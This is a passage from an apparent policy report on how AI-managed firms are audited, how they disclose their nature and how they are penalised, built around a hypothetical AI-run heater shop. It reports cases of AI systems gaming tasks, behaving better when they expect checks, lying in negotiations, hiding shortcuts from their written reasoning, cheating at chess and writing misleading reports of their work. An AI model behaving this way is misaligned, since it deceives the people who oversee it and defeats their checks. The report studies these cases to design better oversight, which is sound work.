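As in the business simulations, an AI manager may behave better when it suspects a test, so a bad result in an obvious test is more informative than a good one. *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed its tasks depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and its grader's ability.

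The owner can't test everything about the model herself, so she relies partly on audits of its developer. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such audits. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception by the developer. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary user, and a software update could make their assessments out of date.

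Even an excellent audit of the developer would not cover the tool that closes each complaint after a refund, because the installer added that tool. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole system by one component. A model that always recognises a dangerous pattern is of little use to the shop if the surrounding software shows it only one complaint at a time.

### How many records to check

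If a share *p* of a firm's transactions is wrongful and an auditor checks *n* of them at random, the chance that she catches at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of a firm's transactions are wrongful, an auditor who checks 299 transactions at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one wrongful one, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99<sup>299</sup>, or just under 0.05. The size of the firm hardly matters as long as it has many more transactions than the auditor checks. When wrongful transactions are rare, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the proportion that are wrongful, so a rate of one in a thousand requires about 3,000 checks.

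The auditor needs 299 checks if she recognises every wrongful transaction she examines, and 598 if she recognises only half of them. If the wrongdoing leaves no trace in the record, no number of checks is enough. In a simulation, Claude Opus 5.5 invented a lower purchase price to bargain with a supplier, and the email on its own would have looked like normal haggling. An auditor could expose the lie only by comparing the email with earlier invoices, so each check has to include that kind of comparison.

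Auditors can also easily read too much into a clean sample. Finding nothing wrong in 299 transactions suggests that the rate of wrongdoing is below about 1%. If a shop's AI manager makes 2,000 decisions a day, almost twenty of them could still be wrongful. The same arithmetic applies to staged tests, where fifty passes without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 6%.

Random checks like the owner's 1% sample would probably miss the heater refunds because they are so rare. A shop of that size makes 42,000 decisions in three weeks, and only nine of them are heater refunds. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor would have to read about 28% of the log, or nearly 12,000 entries, which would take almost 400 hours at two minutes each. Sorting all refunds by product and reading the complaints about the products with the most refunds would be far quicker.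 She should still check some entries at random, because an AI manager that knew which records she always read could keep those in order and misbehave elsewhere.

### Evidence the AI manager writes

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. This text might show whether the AI manager overlooked a product's danger or noticed it and kept selling the product. Its value as evidence depends partly on how the developer trained the model.

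*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a mistake at Google that shows how training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. In a small training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, where terms connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent. But the model kept taking shortcuts, and features typical of them became 26% more common in its solutions, according to the safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

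The run was not part of any model that Google released, and the figures would differ elsewhere. An auditor should still ask the developer whether it ever trained the model on the content of its reasoning. Even before the penalty had much effect, the model's reasoning left out about one shortcut in nine, so a log without incriminating reasoning does not show that an AI manager did nothing wrong.

Agents' reports about their own work are weaker evidence still. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way of training AI models. Neither came close to the human method that Epoch used for comparison. Both repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a good score more likely by chance, and their working transcripts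 show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them.

Owen and Bye observe that the reports were not directly untrue but left out the facts a reader most needed. The heater shop's AI manager could do the same in a weekly summary for the owner: "Nine heater refunds processed, all customers answered within the hour." Other reports are false. In its documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledges cases of the model "fabricating research results", according to R&D World.

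An auditor should trust records from outside the firm most, such as a bank statement or the customer's own copy of an email. Automatic logs of tool calls come next, provided the AI manager cannot edit them. The AI manager's recorded reasoning is more useful when it counts against the AI manager than when it excuses it, much as an admission is more convincing than a denial. For example, if an entry about a heater said "ninth overheating report, but the heater is our best seller", an inspector would have good evidence that the AI manager had noticed the danger, whereas "No safety concern identified" would do very little to show that it had missed it.

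### Who audits, and who pays

The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as examples of the risk when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. They recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, that standard terms make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditors and the companies they audit. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on those companies.

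If an installer has set up 400 heater shops and recommends the same auditor to all of them, the auditor risks losing 400 clients by reporting that the installer's complaints tool is dangerous. A single shop is too small a client to put that pressure on an auditor. A regulator or insurer could reduce the pressure by assigning auditors to shops at random.

An auditor also needs the freedom to publish her evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose where they depended on missing evidence. That is much better than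 silent removal, but readers still have to take much of the argument on trust. The heater shop has far fewer secrets worth protecting. It might reasonably withhold customers' addresses and suppliers' prices, but not the number of complaints about a product.

Another AI agent could audit the shop cheaply. It could read all 42,000 entries, so it wouldn't miss rare wrongs that a sample might leave out. However, copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If the AI manager misfiles 100 of every 1,000 safety complaints, an auditor that misses a tenth of them independently of the manager would overlook about ten of those 100. A copy of the manager might overlook all of them.

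Using another developer's model for the audit should help, though the two models may have learned from much of the same text. Like the owner's alarm, the AI auditor should work from the customers' original messages. It should also treat everything in the log as evidence, never as instructions, because otherwise the AI manager could add a note telling it to ignore a transaction. The owner can test the AI auditor by planting invented complaints. If it finds 46 out of 50, it misses about 8% of complaints like those, and a person can investigate why.

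### Delaware's rules on records

The draft bill from the Delaware House of Representatives requires the AI manager to keep a signed record of "any action" it takes. The owner must do the same for her own actions. Signing means attaching an electronic symbol or process to a record, intending to adopt the record. A signature helps prove who made an entry, but not that the entry is true.

During the trial, the definition of a record includes everything an AI agent receives as input or creates as output. That covers all nine complaints, the owner's instructions and probably the AI manager's written reasoning. The company that owns the AIC must keep the records for at least two years after it leaves the trial. It must also report adverse events, submit periodic reports, and let the secretary of state inspect the records promptly on request.

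These duties are stronger than those of an ordinary small company, and the broad definition partly makes up for the rule's focus on actions. The AI manager would not have to sign anything about its failure to withdraw the heater, but the complaints would still be on file. The owner would have to record a switch to a different model, since that is her action. But if the developer updated the model on its own servers, nobody within the AIC would have acted, and the draft does not expressly require a record of the version in use.

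The draft also does not require tamper-evident storage or an independent audit. Inspection depends on an official knowing what to ask for, and a shop that makes 2,000 decisions a day would make 1.46 million in a two-year test. The secretary of state might suspend the AIC over a missing record. But under the draft, failing to observe management formalities is not by itself a reason to make the owner pay the company's debts, and the owner would probably argue that keeping records is such a formality.

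The two-year limit is also shorter than the time some customers have to sue. Another part of the draft gives them three years after an AIC dissolves and publishes a notice. A customer who sued in the third year could find that the owner had lawfully deleted the log. Courts generally expect people to preserve evidence once they anticipate a lawsuit, but that helps only customers whose claims the owner could anticipate. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring owners to keep the records for as long as customers can sue.

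### The paperwork objection

Critics of audit complain that it produces documents instead of better conduct. *Rethinking corporate responsibility in the age of Artificial Intelligence* (Pazdera, 2026) argues that many companies respond to AI rules with documentation and formal processes, and neglect the ethical problems behind their decisions. A company may then defend a decision by pointing to its policy, without caring whether the person affected was treated fairly. Brundage and colleagues favour audits, but also worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise".

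The heater shop could easily pass an audit of that kind while the heater stayed on sale, because it logged every complaint, answered each customer within the hour and paid every refund. AI makes this problem worse in one respect, because a language model can produce as many policies and risk assessments as an auditor could want, at almost no cost.

But an auditor can also test whether an AI-run firm's conduct has changed. After a bad finding, a human company might send its staff on a course, and years could pass before anyone knew whether it had worked. In the heater shop, the auditor can rerun the nine complaints on a copy of the AI manager before and after the owner adds a counter. If the copy kept the heater on sale in 95 of 100 runs before the change and in two of 100 after it, the audit has led to better handling of those complaints. She should also test the copy with new complaints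 about other products, in case the owner fixed only the example in the audit report.

Expecting an audit may also change how an agent behaves. The finding about DeepSeek v4 Pro suggests that some models game their tasks less when they expect somebody competent to check, although that experiment did not involve selling dangerous goods. An agent that behaves well because it expects a check may behave worse where it expects none, so the owner has a reason to make checks unpredictable and spread them across the whole business.

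Whether an audit can prevent harm also depends on its timing. An annual audit in March would have described the heater problem accurately, but the fire had happened three months earlier. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic examinations with continuous automated monitoring and with reviews that start when something serious happens. In the heater shop, the second report of overheating could have started such a review on 9 November, which could have prevented the fire if the reviewer had the power to take the heater off sale.

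## What the firm must disclose

The owner could have learned about the heater from an audit in November, but the tenth customer would still not have known. Suppose she ordered hers on 1 December. By then the shop had received nine reports of overheating and had put none of them on its product page. If she had seen them there, she would probably have bought a different heater. A disclosure prevents harm only if it reaches someone who can still act on it, so a firm must disclose different facts to different people at different times.

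### Four audiences

| Audience | What they have to decide | What the heater shop would reveal | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers and suppliers | Whether to deal with the shop | Safety reports about the product, the company's limited liability and funds, that software answers messages, how to reach a person | Before they order or sign |
| People harmed | Whom to claim against | The owner, any insurer, earlier complaints about the product | As soon as they report the harm |
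| Regulators | Whether to stop sales or order a recall | The overheating reports, the number sold, the list of buyers | Within a day of the second report |
| The public | Whether to allow such firms | Totals of complaints, accidents and suspensions | At regular intervals |

Customers and suppliers need different facts. A wholesaler that delivers 500 heaters to the firm on credit wants to know how much money the firm has, while a customer buying one heater mainly wants to know whether the heaters have scorched anyone's carpet.

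Existing law covers part of the third row. A US retailer that learns of a possible serious hazard in a product must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately, normally within 24 hours. But under the Commission's rules, a firm counts as having the information once an official or employee who can appreciate its significance receives it. The heater shop has no employees, so its lawyer could argue that the 24 hours never began. The Commission could fix this by counting the 24 hours from when a complaint reaches the firm's inbox.

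### Delaware's notice

During Delaware's trial, an AIC would have to give each counterparty a notice before interacting with it. Section 8008 of the draft from the Delaware House of Representatives requires the notice to include:

- the name, contact details and registration number of the company that owns the AIC
- the fact that the AIC and its owner have a liability shield for the transaction
- a statement that Delaware does not endorse or recommend the business
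- the date on which the test should end, and a warning that it may end sooner
- contact details for complaints to the secretary of state or, about lawbreaking and consumer protection, the attorney general
- the fact that anyone who goes ahead with the deal accepts Delaware's Court of Chancery as the only court for disputes about it.

The firm must tell its customers much more than an ordinary LLC does, but the required notice doesn't include the fact that an AI agent manages the company. The company's name must contain "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation, but few shoppers would know what "AIC" stands for. The notice also omits the company's funds, past complaints, and the state laws from which the committee has exempted it. Those exemptions could matter a great deal, but nobody yet knows what they will be. Two members of the state's AI committee told Spotlight Delaware that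 they could not foresee which rules applicants would want to escape. The committee running the trial could add any of these facts to the notice without a new law.

Because the draft counts only organisations as counterparties, the tenth customer would receive this notice only if lawmakers widened the definition.

### Clicking past the notice

Suppose a customer receives the notice on her phone, closes it without reading it, and then buys a heater. The draft treats her as having agreed to the jurisdiction of the Court of Chancery. This is not unusual, because courts often enforce terms that people had a fair chance to read. Whether she has really consented depends on the part of the notice in question.

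Most of the notice is information, which can do some good even if few people read it, because a cautious buyer or a journalist may spot something and tell others. But the clause about the court takes away a right, and it binds everyone who clicks. A customer in Arizona with a claim for a $40 refund would be unlikely to go to court in Delaware over it. She might for a claim of $400,000, but the court would hear it without a jury. It is hard to say she agreed to that if she didn't know about the clause when she clicked.

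Even customers who read the statement about the liability shield cannot tell what it means for them. A statement such as "If this product burns down your home, the company has about $60,000 to pay you" would be far more useful.

The draft also treats outsiders as knowing everything in an AIC's public filings. That is reasonable for a wholesaler, which can check a register before giving credit, but not for someone buying a heater. The buyer would be treated as knowing the shop's statement of purpose, which she has never seen, even though the shop's owner would not automatically be presumed to know about complaints in the company's inbox.

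Now suppose the fire spreads to the flat above. The neighbour never dealt with the shop and received no notice, so he has agreed to nothing. But another part of section 8008 gives the Court of Chancery exclusive jurisdiction over disputes "arising out of or in connection with" a transaction in the trial, and the shop could argue that the fire was connected with the sale. He might then have to sue in a court he never accepted. The liability shield also limits what he can collect. A better notice would not help him, because he had no decision to make about the purchase, and he needs either the heater taken off the market or a company with enough money to pay him.

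### What the state would keep secret

Delaware's officials would know far more than the shop's customers. Under section 8011 of the draft, the records that officials obtain from applicants and owners, including the periodic reports, are not public records, so freedom-of-information requests could not be used to get them. Officials could share them with other agencies, foreign regulators, grand juries and state auditors. Quinn writes that the exemption raises questions about transparency and accountability.

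Secrecy is reasonable partly because the state wants owners to report failures frankly, and an owner who expected competitors to read her report would write a vaguer one or stay out of the trial. The records may also contain customers' addresses and suppliers' prices, or explain how to manipulate the AI manager. If a report quoted a message that had persuaded an AI manager to give away stock, other people could use it too.

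The purpose of the trial is an argument against secrecy. Patibanda-Sanchez, the secretary of state, told the June meeting that the state wants to test AICs before making them a permanent part of its law. If only officials see the evidence, nobody else can check their verdict, even though the state would earn fees from a favourable verdict. Any interim reports may cover the number of applicants, general categories of business and test results, but need not name any firm. A customer choosing between two AICs could not find out that one had forty complaints against it.

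When officials share a complaint or the results of an investigation with another agency, section 8011 bars the company that owns the AIC from disclosing that information to the general public unless the law requires it. This rule has little to do with trade secrets. Read literally, it could stop the owner of the heater shop from warning people by publishing an official finding that the heater was dangerous.

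American pilots report near misses in confidence to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the reports. Delaware could adopt a similar compromise by keeping technical details and prices secret but publishing complaints against each AIC, and its accidents and suspensions, within a month. Some owners would then be less frank about accidents. But customers and insurers would learn of many accidents anyway, so secrecy mainly encourages owners to be frank about failures that have not yet hurt anyone.

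### The EU's duty to reveal AI

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act is more general. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission and national authorities began to enforce it, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The delay to the Act's high-risk rules did not affect Article 50(1).

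The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the rule, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. If the heater shop sold to people in the EU, the company would probably count as the provider, because it had the system built and runs it under its own name. The AI manager would have to identify itself as an AI at the start of its first exchange with each customer. A sentence in the terms and conditions would not be enough, and neither would calling the agent an "assistant". The Commission lists complaints handling among the settings where people are more likely to be misled and may need reminders. Providers can skip the notice only if the use of AI is so obvious that an average person would have almost no doubt about it.

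The Commission also expects agents that negotiate or sign contracts to disclose whom they act for. This would help the shop's suppliers, but a court might not enforce it because Article 50(1) requires only that people be told they are dealing with AI.

The rule covers conversations with AI but not management by AI. A customer who clicks "buy" without sending a message has not conversed with the AI manager, so the shop need not tell her that software chose the heater. Two agents negotiating with each other need not identify themselves either, if no person sees the exchange. The article also doesn't require the shop to mention the nine complaints. EU consumer law is more useful there, because it prohibits misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics, which include its risks.

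Anyone affected can complain to a national authority. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small businesses. A shop with a turnover of €500,000 would pay at most €15,000. Gardhouse and colleagues add that duties based on providers' disclosures do not adequately address responsibility spread across several companies. In the heater shop, customers could learn that they were writing to an AI without learning that the installer's tool closed every complaint after a refund.

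### Who owns the company

A company's name is of limited use to a customer who cannot find out who is behind it. An AIC's certificate of formation is public and must name its owner. But during the trial, that owner would be another company, and if it were an ordinary Delaware LLC, its own certificate would not have to name its members. The customer might then learn only the name of the LLC or its representative, who does not have to be the person who takes the profits.

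Other countries require more. The United Kingdom has a public register of the people who own or control more than a quarter of a company. EU countries also keep registers of ultimate owners, but in 2022 the Court of Justice held that opening them to everyone violated owners' privacy. A 2024 directive instead gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating money laundering. It is less clear whether someone whose flat was burnt would qualify.

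The owner of a small shop has a real privacy concern, since she may not want every angry customer to know where she lives. Delaware could address this by recording the name of the person at the end of the chain of ownership and releasing it, without a home address, to officials and to anyone who reports a serious injury or loss. This would make it easier to trace the firm's acts to a person, though that person might still be unable to pay for the harm.

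Customers also need someone who can answer them. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes two visitors who tried to buy mugs at Andon Market in June. Luna was offline, and the attendant had no authority to take payment. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, some of which Luna did not answer, and the mugs arrived broken. Such a delay is an annoyance when buying a mug, but someone reporting a scorched carpet needs to be able to reach a human the same day.

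### What happens when people are told

Owners will resist these duties if disclosure loses them customers, and in some settings it does. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, tested a voice chatbot that phoned 11,000 lorry drivers for a Chinese freight platform. When the chatbot identified itself at the start of the call, drivers were about 11% less likely to respond. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust, whether or not the participants already suspected it.

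In an experiment on political persuasion, showing people a chatbot's instructions made it less persuasive, while only labelling it as AI did not. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved their opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. A third group saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim, and moved by only 6.3 points.

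The label probably failed because people already knew without it that they had talked to an AI. At least 98% of every group knew, including the group that saw no label. A driver who answers a phone call from an AI may not know. A firm therefore has the strongest motive to hide its AI when customers would assume it is a person unless told, which is also when they most need to be told.

Firms may have more to lose by disclosing what the agent is trying to achieve. For the heater shop, that would mean telling customers that the AI manager's only instruction is to run the shop at a profit. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites a finding that, when the profit motive is explicit, people may be willing to pay less for products recommended by an AI than for those recommended by a human. But a warning protects only some buyers. In a shopping experiment where one product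 in five was sponsored, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that more than half of participants still chose a sponsored product after learning that the chatbot would promote some products. When sponsored products merely appeared among search results, 22.4% chose one.

Firms can also obey a disclosure rule and still offset much of the loss it causes. Xu and colleagues found that drivers were more likely to respond and to show interest in an order when a chatbot used interjections and filler words, and results improved even when the chatbot had identified itself. A regulator who checked only whether the chatbot identified itself would miss this tactic.

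An AI manager can decide on its own to hide that AI runs the firm, as Luna did with job applicants. Luna called being run by AI "not something I'd lead with in a job listing". A disclosure rule that applied to every firm would reduce the motive to hide it, since an honest shop would no longer lose customers to rivals that kept quiet. The rule might also reduce the loss of trust, because *Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports that people penalise AI-written text when they believe that only some of what they are reading comes from AI.

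The owner should not leave the disclosure to the AI manager, even if she tells it to be honest. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested whether AI models disclose that they are AI when asked, and found that they did so less often when their instructions described a character at length, even if those instructions did not mention disclosure. Adding an order to always disclose helped in some settings and made almost no difference in others. A permanent banner on the website and a recorded message at the start of each call would avoid this problem, because neither depends on the AI manager.

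## Compensation, punishment and deterrence

A penalty can compensate the injured, prevent a repetition or express blame, and achieving one of these may do little for the others. A warning on the product page might have stopped the tenth customer from buying the heater, but after the fire she needs money for her flat. She probably also wants somebody punished, and the inspector wants to be sure that the shop won't sell another dangerous product next winter. If an insurer pays the $400,000, the customer is compensated, but the AI manager may carry on as before. A court could stop the sales by closing the shop, but the customer would still be $340,000 short.

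### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call people who cause harm but cannot pay for it judgment-proof, because winning a court judgment against them brings in little or nothing. Their victims go uncompensated, and the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that judgment-proof people also have too little reason to prevent the harm.

Suppose the shop's complaints tool has a fault that could let a dangerous product go unnoticed, with a 2% chance of causing a fire in a block of flats and $1,000,000 of harm. Fixing the fault would cost $5,000. The expected harm is 2% of $1,000,000, or $20,000, so the repair is well worth making. But if the firm has only $50,000, that is the most it can lose. Its expected loss is $1,000, so if it considers only its own money, it will not make the repair.

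A repair is financially worthwhile for the firm only if *p* × *w* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of harm, *w* is the amount the firm stands to lose and *c* is the cost of the repair. If the repair costs $5,000 and the chance of harm is 0.02, *w* has to exceed $5,000 ÷ 0.02, or $250,000.

| What the firm can lose | Expected loss if it does nothing | Does a $5,000 repair pay? |
|---|---|---|
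| $50,000 | $1,000 | No |
| $250,000 | $5,000 | It breaks even |
| $500,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| $1,000,000 | $20,000 | Yes |

A larger fine does not help, because a firm with $50,000 can lose only $50,000, even if it is fined $10 million. Weak enforcement makes the problem worse. If inspectors traced the fire to the shop only half the time, the repair would be worth its cost to the firm only if the firm had at least $500,000 to lose.

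Small firms run by people have the same problem, but their managers may make the repair anyway because they would be ashamed if a fire broke out or because they fear prison. An AI manager told only to make a profit has neither motive unless its training has given it something similar.

### Delaware's capital rule

The draft from the Delaware House of Representatives would require an AIC to keep money in reserve. The company must be able to stay in business and pay its debts on time, and it must have enough capital for the kind of business it does. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or safe short-term securities. The owner cannot take out profits if the company would then fail to meet these requirements.

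The draft leaves the minimum amount for the secretary of state to set. A single figure for every AIC would work badly. In Shavell's example $250,000 is just enough, but a shop selling greeting cards would need far less, and the small nuclear power plant that the draft's main author was willing to consider would need far more. The definition doesn't prevent the secretary from setting a different amount for each firm, and applicants must already describe the risks of their business.

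The test also counts contingent liabilities, which are debts the company will owe only if a particular event happens. By 27 November the heater shop had sold 212 heaters. If one heater in 5,000 starts a fire that does $400,000 of damage, the expected cost of those sales is $16,960, which the company's $60,000 would cover. But nine reports of overheating from 212 heaters suggest a much higher risk. At one fire per 1,000 heaters, the expected cost is $84,800, so the company failed the test that day.

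This matters because section 81-303 gives the owner extra protection only if the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time of the act. The customer's lawyer would therefore argue about the company's finances on the day the AI manager refunded the ninth complaint. If the capital was inadequate, the owner would have to top it up, and a creditor could enforce that duty. The customer could also use the ordinary legal arguments for reaching an owner's money, such as that the company was merely her instrument. It makes sense for a more dangerous product to weaken the owner's protection, but she cannot be sure beforehand that she is protected, because that depends on an estimate of risk that a court would make after a fire.

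The shield also fails if the owner used the company for a "willful violation of law". The draft defines this to include conduct that the violator should have known was illegal, which comes close to carelessness. Even so, the customer would have to show that the owner *used* the company to break the law, which is hard to prove if the owner only looked at its bank balance.

The customer might not receive all of the capital either. Under the draft, an owner who has lent money to an AIC is one of its creditors when it closes. Suppose the owner had lent the shop $100,000 and had not been required to top up its capital. If her claim ranked equally with the customer's $400,000, the customer would get $48,000 of the remaining $60,000 and the owner $12,000. If the loan were secured on the company's assets, the owner might take all $60,000. Courts sometimes rank an insider's loan behind other claims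 when it would otherwise be unfair to other creditors, but lawmakers could rank all such loans last.

### Insurance and unlimited liability

The draft allows an AIC to buy liability insurance but doesn't require it. Compulsory cover of $1,000,000 would pay for all the harm in Shavell's example, and a small firm could afford it more easily than $1,000,000 of capital.

Whether insurance would also prevent the fire depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer that knew about the fault would charge roughly $20,000 extra for it, so the owner would save money by spending $5,000 on the repair. An insurer that could not detect the fault would charge the same premium whether or not the firm repaired it, so the firm would have even less reason to make the repair than it had without insurance. Making the firm pay the first $50,000 of any claim would only restore the original $1,000 incentive.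 But an insurer can test a copy of an AI manager with staged complaints before quoting a price, which it cannot do with a human shopkeeper.

Shops that share a model are also harder to insure because they can all fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops that all have this fault. If the fires are independent of one another, it can expect about 200 claims, costing $200 million, and the total will not vary much. If instead the fault can only be triggered in every shop at once, by an update to the shared model, there is a 98% chance of no claims and a 2% chance of claims worth $10 billion. The average cost is still $200 million, but few insurers could survive a $10 billion loss. Insurers would probably limit how many shops with the same model they covered.

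Liability policies also usually exclude harm that the insured party intended. An insurer could refuse to pay the tenth customer by using Delaware's presumption about intent to argue that the AI manager meant to cause the fire. Lawmakers could prevent this by stating that the presumption does not apply to insurance contracts.

The other alternative is unlimited liability, under which the owner pays whatever the company cannot. In Shavell's example, an owner with $300,000 of her own would have $350,000 at stake, including the firm's money. Her expected loss would be $7,000, so she would order the repair. With only $100,000 of her own, her expected loss would be $3,000, and she would not order it. Unlimited liability works well only for owners with enough to lose, and it may lead richer people to leave dangerous businesses to poorer ones. It would also achieve little in Delaware's trial, where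 every owner would itself be a company.

Brensing proposes placing a human-controlled holding company above each AI-run firm to bear the ultimate liability, and says a pilot using limited companies in the EU is in preparation. But a holding company can pay only what it has, so Shavell's figures apply to it too. Brensing also describes a plan by Okuno and Okuno for a single LLC that puts each use of an AI model in a separate compartment with its own assets. Claims from a fire caused by the heater business would then not reach the same owner's greeting-card business. This protects the card business's creditors but leaves less money for the tenth customer.

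Compulsory insurance is the best of these ways to compensate the victim. A simpler way for lawmakers to prevent harm is to order the repair. Shavell argued that safety rules have an advantage over lawsuits when those who cause harm cannot pay for it. An inspector can make every shop count safety complaints by product before any fire occurs, whether the shop has $50,000 or $5 million. But the inspector has to know which repair is needed, and with a new kind of business she often won't.

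### Harari's objection

President Milei announced Argentina's plan in an article entitled "Argentina Invites AI to Free Itself" (RealClearWorld, *Milei's AI Gamble*, 2026). In *Se l'intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende* (2026), the historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that prison, the strongest deterrent for human managers, has no effect on software. He argues that chief executives fear bankruptcy but fear ten years in prison more. It is unclear what penalty could deter an AI instead.

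Harari adds that an AI facing bankruptcy might do anything to avoid it, since bankruptcy would be like death for the AI. He cites an experiment by the non-profit Palisade Research in which models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek played chess against a strong program. The models often cheated by tampering with the game when they were about to lose.

Harari is right that an AI manager cannot go to prison. Losing that deterrent matters most for firms with little money, because prison can deter people who have no assets for a court to take. The owner can still go to prison, but prosecutors would struggle to prove a serious crime against an owner who never read the complaints.

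The argument about bankruptcy partly undermines the conclusion it is meant to support, because money can influence an agent that would do anything to avoid bankruptcy. The danger arises when a firm is already close to ruin. Suppose a shop has $50,000 and is certain to lose all of it in a fine. A fraud with a one-in-ten chance of bringing in $200,000 now looks attractive, because the shop would have nothing left to lose to a second fine. Human owners gamble this way too. Regulators can reduce the danger by stepping in before the money runs out.

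### Why software might respond to fines

Arbel and colleagues argue that the law can deter AI agents without frightening them. They first explain why punishing only the people behind an agent is not enough. If a Wal-Mart employee murdered several people, it would be perverse for the law to hold only Wal-Mart liable, because the company usually cannot foresee or prevent such a crime, whereas the employee can choose not to commit it. Careful owners of AI-run firms usually cannot foresee or prevent an AI's crimes either, so the law needs some way to influence the AI itself.

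Their argument for the A-corp, the company that people own and AIs run, has five steps:

1. AI agents pursue goals and adjust to costs and obstacles. For example, an agent that finds its hardware too slow will move its work to the cloud.
2. Almost any goal requires resources. A shop needs stock and money, and the agent needs computing power to run at all.
3. The A-corp owns these resources. An AI agent has no legal identity outside the company, so it cannot own them itself.
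4. If the A-corp breaks the law, a court can take its property, which makes the AI manager less able to achieve its goal.
5. A competent AI manager will therefore take precautions, even if it gives the law no weight for its own sake.

An AI agent with almost any goal has a reason to gather money and power. AI safety researchers usually treat this as a warning, but Arbel and colleagues see an opportunity in it, because a court can threaten to take away whatever the agent needs.

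A penalty works only if it affects the agent that did wrong. In a thought experiment about identical twins, Anna and Betty, Anna gets the blame for everything. If Betty does not care about her sister, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty. If the twins want exactly the same things, punishing Anna still achieves little, because Betty can keep the money and carry on for both. An AI-run firm may contain hundreds of agents, some with shared goals and some with competing ones, and no outsider can tell which agents share goals and which compete.

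Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to solve this problem themselves, first through incentives. Whoever holds the company's master key can spend all its money, and the company is liable for everything that agents do with its certificate. An AI manager that has to book a flight to Istanbul would not share the key with a copy instructed to book one to Copenhagen. It might let the copy compare prices for the car to the airport, and give it more powers if it proved reliable. Control would therefore stay with agents that have the same goals, and a fine on the company would affect them all.

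Some AI managers will misjudge other agents. When a company's agents have conflicting goals, they spend its money working against one another until it can no longer pay for computing power and closes. The companies that survive are those whose agents work towards the same goals. Owners also learn which models run companies well, and developers improve the others.

### The objections they consider

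One objection is that penalties work on people through fear and pain, which AI agents may not have. Arbel and colleagues reply that their argument depends only on how agents behave. They use "wants" to mean that an agent acts in ways that tend to bring something about, and point out that even bacteria swim towards nutrients and away from toxins. This is a good answer, but it doesn't show how reliably a particular model responds to penalties.

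Another objection is that an AI might behave well only until it had enough power to misbehave, and that an A-corp would help it gain that power. They answer that agents would otherwise acquire resources in less visible ways. Property in an A-corp can be confiscated, and an agent that can prosper lawfully has less to gain from breaking the rules. They also expect other A-corps, which benefit from legal order, to help defend it. That expectation is weak for an offence such as price-fixing, in which the other firms may be taking part.

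A related fear is that successful A-corps would end up owning much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation will go to someone in any case, and that governments could tax A-corps and distribute the revenue. People could also still vote to ban AI-run firms from critical industries.

They favour limited liability for owners at first, partly because it would encourage people to register A-corps. They accept that courts may need to hold owners liable more often, and that the law could even make owners' liability unlimited. They may need that option soon, because the more reliably AI managers respond to financial incentives, as their argument expects, the more exactly Shavell's problem applies. An AI manager that responded perfectly would leave a fault alone if the repair cost $5,000 and the expected loss was only $1,000.

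Competition could make this worse, because it removes firms that waste their own money much more reliably than firms that risk other people's homes. Suppose 100 firms with $50,000 each leave the fault unrepaired. On average, two of them cause a fire and lose everything, a total of $100,000, but together the 100 firms have saved $500,000 on repairs. The surviving firms are richer than careful competitors.

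### When the owner starts again

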